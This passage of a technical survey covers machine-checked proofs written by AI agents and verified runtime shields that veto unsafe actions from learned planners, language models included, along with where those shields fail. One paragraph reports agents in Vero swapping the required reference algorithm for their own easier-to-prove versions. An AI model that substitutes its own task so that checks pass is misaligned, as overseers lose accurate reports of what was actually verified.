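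The usual obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models now do much of this work, and a proof checker can reject any mistake they make. In September 2025, the best model in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) produced verified code for 76% of one set of tasks in Dafny, but only 31% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Results from 2026 are far stronger:

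- Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 318 theorems in a library where earlier language-model provers had managed about one in eight.
- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and network protocols, and left it to the prover to decide whether the code was correct.
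- In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents work in parallel on verifying the xv6 operating-system kernel. Their proof development has reached 1.6 million lines.
- In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), Claude Code wrote an entire compiler and the proofs that the code it generates is correct.
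- In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code built verified versions of more than 30 published algorithms.

Of these projects, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) is the closest to autonomous systems. It applied automated agents to three existing codebases with almost no human labour. The agents proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

Letting the model write both the code and the proof can help, because it can choose code that is easy to verify. In *Vero* (2026), agents did this in at least five cases by replacing the reference algorithm. They proved all 250 required properties of their own versions, but only 201 when they had to use the reference code. However, the researchers found these cases by looking among the agents' successes, and in 17 other cases the agents completed every proof only when they had to use the reference code.

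Language models can now help verify the motion as well. The main drawback of separate checking for neural networks was that somebody had to find an invariant and prove it. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proofs for the hybrid-systems prover KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof, KeYmaera X tries it, and if it fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. This method proved all five test cases, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. The cases included a train with air brakes and a reactor cooling system that had taken a human expert three days.

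One case concerns a forest where managers can add prey x and predators y at unpredictable intervals. Between additions, the populations follow

ẋ = ax − bxy and ẏ = dxy − gy

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the managers bring both populations up to these levels, they stay there however long the wait before the next addition. GPT-5 used this to write a 49-line proof that covers unlimited time and every permitted value of a, b, d and g. The proof assumes that neither population starts above its balanced level and that both levels are above the required minimum.

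In four of the five cases, the system proved that a safe choice exists and also worked out a set of permitted actions. Teuber and colleagues' method needs this kind of set before it can check a neural network against a proof about motion. If this works on larger systems, a language model could supply the hardest part of verifying a different learned planner, and nobody would have to trust the language model because KeYmaera X checks its answer.

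A proof covers only the code and properties included in it. *log who watches the watchers* describes a crash in lean-zip, an AI-written compression program with machine-checked proofs. A 156-byte file falsely listed as containing several exabytes makes the program run out of memory. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but not the code that reads the file's header. In a car, the proofs could similarly leave out the code that classifies sensor readings as "safe".

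People can skip 1.6 million lines of proof, but they need to read the theorem and its assumptions, especially if a language model wrote those too. For a sorting program, the theorem is just that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For a car's decision layer, the theorem has to include the traffic rules, the meaning of each predicate and assumptions about other road users, so code could easily be proved correct against a wrong rule about stop signs.

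## Can a verified filter make up for an unverified planner?

If engineers can't verify a planner, they can pass each action it proposes through a *shield*, a small verified component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

The proof covers every action that any planner could propose, so the planner's size doesn't matter. The planner could be a network with 64 units, a language model or a human pilot, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists as a possible main controller. Dennis and colleagues model-checked the satellite's decision-maker. With a shield, engineers instead verify a much simpler decision layer that only vetoes actions and can again take a short list of inputs that people chose. They don't learn from this whether the planner performs its task well.

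### A game against the car in front

Suppose a car follows another at a gap of 0 to 4 cells, where 0 is a collision. At each step, the following car shortens the gap by one cell, keeps it the same, or widens it by one. The leader may then brake, which shortens the gap by one cell. A gap above 4 counts as 4.

To find out which actions are safe, engineers treat this as a *safety game*, in which the environment is an opponent trying to force a collision:

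1. Start with all the states that are not bad, here gaps 1 to 4.
2. Remove every state from which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set, whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that are certain to stay inside the set.

These are the gaps that can result from each action:

| Gap now | Close up | Hold | Back off |
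|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Every gap from 1 to 4 has at least one safe action, so step 2 removes nothing. The shield permits only backing off at gap 1, holding or backing off at gap 2, and any action at gap 3 or above.

If the leader could shorten the gap by two cells, no shield could keep this car safe. At gap 1, even backing off could end in a collision, so 1 drops out. Backing off from 2 could lead to 1, so 2 drops out in the next round, followed by 3 and then 4, which leaves no states.

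The same calculation makes a shield account for later steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and after any change the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

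Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is certain to prevent.

### From backup controllers to shields

The idea is older than today's learned planners. Crenshaw (2008) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. The module only has to check whether the backup could still recover from the state that a command leads to, not whether the command is a good one.

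Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control forever. Their version returns control to the neural controller and retrains it while the system is running. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching back once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use large pretrained models, and notes that the backup doesn't have to do everything the learned controller can.

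A shield works on one action at a time, so the planner chooses again at the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues tried placing the shield before the planner, where it lists the permitted actions, and after the planner, where it corrects unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the shield has to stay on after training because the planner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions.

In the shielding experiments, a simulated car steered by a neural network learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test. But crashing also lost points in the driving task, so safer behavior mostly earned more reward too.

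### A run-time test taken from a proof

The game must have a finite number of states. For continuous motion, one option is to divide the state space into a grid, as *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead starts from a hybrid-systems proof that leaves the choice among safe actions open. Teuber and colleagues used such a proof to check in advance that a network always picks a permitted action, whereas Fulton and Platzer check each action as the system runs, so the planner may propose any number of unsafe actions.

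ModelPlex derives two monitors from the proof. The *controller monitor* checks actions against the same kind of formula that Teuber and colleagues used. The *model monitor* checks whether the last movement matched the model's physics. For example, a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second should reach 12 metres per second and cover 11 metres in one second. If the observed movement doesn't match, the safety proof no longer applies.

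Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simple cruise control, with a learner that built a table of scores for each state and action. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting policies from 12,848 starting states:

| | Crashed | Lost the car in front | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tests | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without them | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The tests prevented every crash, but the car fell behind from 96% of the starting states. (The paper's text describes fewer such cases, which contradicts its table.) The learner performed badly with or without the tests, which mainly replaced crashes with falling behind.

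### What caution costs

A train offers a clearer view of the cost. It has to stop before a point e on the track, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a model in which it may always brake but may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

This is the earlier cruise-control rule with the fixed point e in place of the leader's stopping point. B is the train's braking rate and T is the longest time between decisions. If the train is moving at 20 metres per second, A and B are 1 metre per second squared, and T is 1 second, the shield permits acceleration only if e is at least 241 metres ahead.

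If the track might slope downhill, the shield has to assume weaker braking. A slope that cuts the braking from 1 to 0.5 metres per second squared doubles the distance needed to stop from 20 metres per second, from 200 to 400 metres. A shield that always assumes the worst slope wastes a lot of time on level track. Feng and colleagues' *adaptive shield* measures the slope as the train runs and relaxes its limits accordingly. The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee allows a small chance of error, such as 1 in 10 million per run. The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values, because it could otherwise pick a subset that looks favourable by chance.

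The table shows the average reward after training. Crash counts are averages too.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks with relatively precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

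No shielded agent crashed. The adaptive shields recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shields, so most of that loss came from missing information about the surroundings. Running the shield added at most 15% to training time.

### When some risk is acceptable

Like other safety checks that ignore probabilities, a classical shield can be too strict, because it blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely. Engineers may prefer to limit the total risk instead, but such a limit is hard to enforce.

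Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident and leave every safe planner alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, and the limit is 50%. Each room offers a safe action and one that always causes an accident. A planner that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, but a planner that takes it in both always has an accident. When the robot is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done in the right one, so blocking the dangerous action could interfere with a safe planner, and allowing it could permit an unsafe one.

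Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from a log of the planner's past choices. They permit recorded choices one at a time, as long as the worst planner that the shield would still let through stays within the limit. They compared this with a common shortcut, which blocks an action if it raises the risk from the current state by more than a fixed amount. These are the results for planners trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%:

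| Task and number of states | Risk with no shield | Actions allowed by classical shield | Actions allowed by shortcut (risk) | Actions allowed by log-based shield (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 15 | 12.5% | 2% | 74% (12.5%) | 97% (12.5%) |
| Battery management, 797 | 47.9% | 77% | About 100% (47.9%) | 91% (9.7%) |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 | 24.0% | 21% | About 100% (24.0%) | 66% (20.0%) |
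| Larger drone delivery, 87,000 | 91.2% | 16% | 92% (13.9%) | 74% (20.0%) |

The classical shield reduced the risk to zero, but in the corridor it overruled 98% of the planner's choices, so the shield was choosing almost every action. The shortcut exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks because small risks add up over a run. The shortcut did better than the log-based shield on the larger drone task, but only by luck, since it guarantees nothing.

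The log-based shields used less than 500 megabytes of memory and answered at least 1,600 queries a second. Another version starts without a log and learns which choices to permit as it goes. It can permit new choices only after a run ends, because updating the shield during a run can let an unsafe planner through even if each version of the shield is safe on its own.

### When the shield can't see the whole state

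Suppose the following car's sensor can report only "near", for gaps 1 and 2, or "far", for gaps 3 and 4. A shield that used only the latest report would have to make the car back off after every "near" report, because the gap might be 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes shields that keep track of every state the system could be in. If the last report was "far" and the car then held its position, the gap is now 2, 3 or 4. If the sensor now reports "near", the gap must be 2, so the car may hold again. To track the possible states, the shield needs to know which changes are possible, but not how likely they are.

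The drawback is that 100 states have about 10³⁰ possible subsets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of these subsets by using several smaller shields, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) splits the model into parts. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) describes a method that can handle billions of subsets.

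### Wrong models and wrong readings

The shield still needs a model of the environment, and the lack of a good model is often the reason for using learning. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without some model nobody can know which actions are unsafe. The model can be coarse, as long as it is an over-approximation.

Software can also learn the model from data, but it has to allow for events missing from the data. If a robot moves 100 times without slipping, the best single estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but the 95% confidence range extends to 3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such ranges to give a guarantee at a chosen confidence level, and shows that shields based on single estimates can be unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*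 (2022) builds a model while the planner is learning, so early mistakes in the model can let unsafe actions through.

If the environment does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield permits every action from then on. Fulton and Platzer's method also lifts its restrictions while the observed movement doesn't match the model, because the proof no longer justifies them. When they randomly disturbed the cars' positions in 5% of steps, the policy trained for 100,000 steps crashed from 5 of the 12,848 starting states. It crashed far less often than without the tests, but safety was no longer guaranteed. In a real car, switching to an emergency procedure would probably be better than lifting the restrictions.

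A filter with a perfect model still fails if its predicates are wrong. If the gap between two cars is 1 but the sensor reports 3, the filter permits closing the gap and the cars collide. In Seaquest, the planner worked from the screen, but the filter received the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the reliance on handcrafted symbolic states a major drawback of methods like these.

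A wider safety margin can make up for a bounded error in a reading, but when a neural network supplies the reading, there may be no provable bound on the error.

### Safe but getting nowhere

As with the earlier safety proofs, a planner can satisfy a shield without making any progress. A shield can even prevent progress, as it did for the robot looking for a bridge. With the fixed shield, the robot could never learn where the bridge was, so it never crossed the river. The adaptive shield let the robot use what it saw, and it learned to switch on its lamp and search along the bank.

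Some shields can also ensure that the agent reaches its goal. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* describes a method that blocks actions that could lead to a state from which reaching the goal is no longer certain. Under mild assumptions, the agent then reaches the goal with probability 1, but not by any particular deadline. The method works only if the goal is reachable with certainty from the start.

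### When there is no safe fallback

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually stop. In the game where the leader takes away two cells, no action is safe anywhere. That result may be an artifact of the model, because a real leader can't keep braking once it has stopped. Adding the leader's speed to the model might restore a safe region, but would make the game larger.

Even if a safe fallback exists, proving that a backup controller always finds it can be as hard as verifying the planner. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids that proof by checking the backup's plans as the system runs. Before accepting a command from the planner, the software needs a sequence of commands that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain. If the sequence passes the check, the software stores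 it and carries out the first command. If not, it continues with the last sequence that passed. Both the planner and the backup can therefore be neural networks. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method needs a safe sequence at the start, and each check has to finish before the next decision is due.

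### Growth with the number of variables

A shield avoids state explosion in the planner, but not in the model of the environment. If a car has to track 20 other vehicles with five possible gaps each, the game has about 10¹⁴ states.

A shield can leave out everything that is irrelevant to safety. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving experiment, the shield used only which sides of the car were close to a wall, not the car's exact position on a 480-by-480-pixel map. This works less well when the danger depends on many things at once, as it does in traffic. Marzari and colleagues report that shields that guarantee safety at run time have so far worked mainly in small, discrete settings.

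A test derived from a hybrid proof doesn't need a table of states. Feng and colleagues' shield only has to evaluate a formula no longer than its specification. The hard part is writing the model and proving it safe. Their four case studies needed 32 proofs. Of these, 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. Kabra and colleagues' results suggest that language models could do some of this work.
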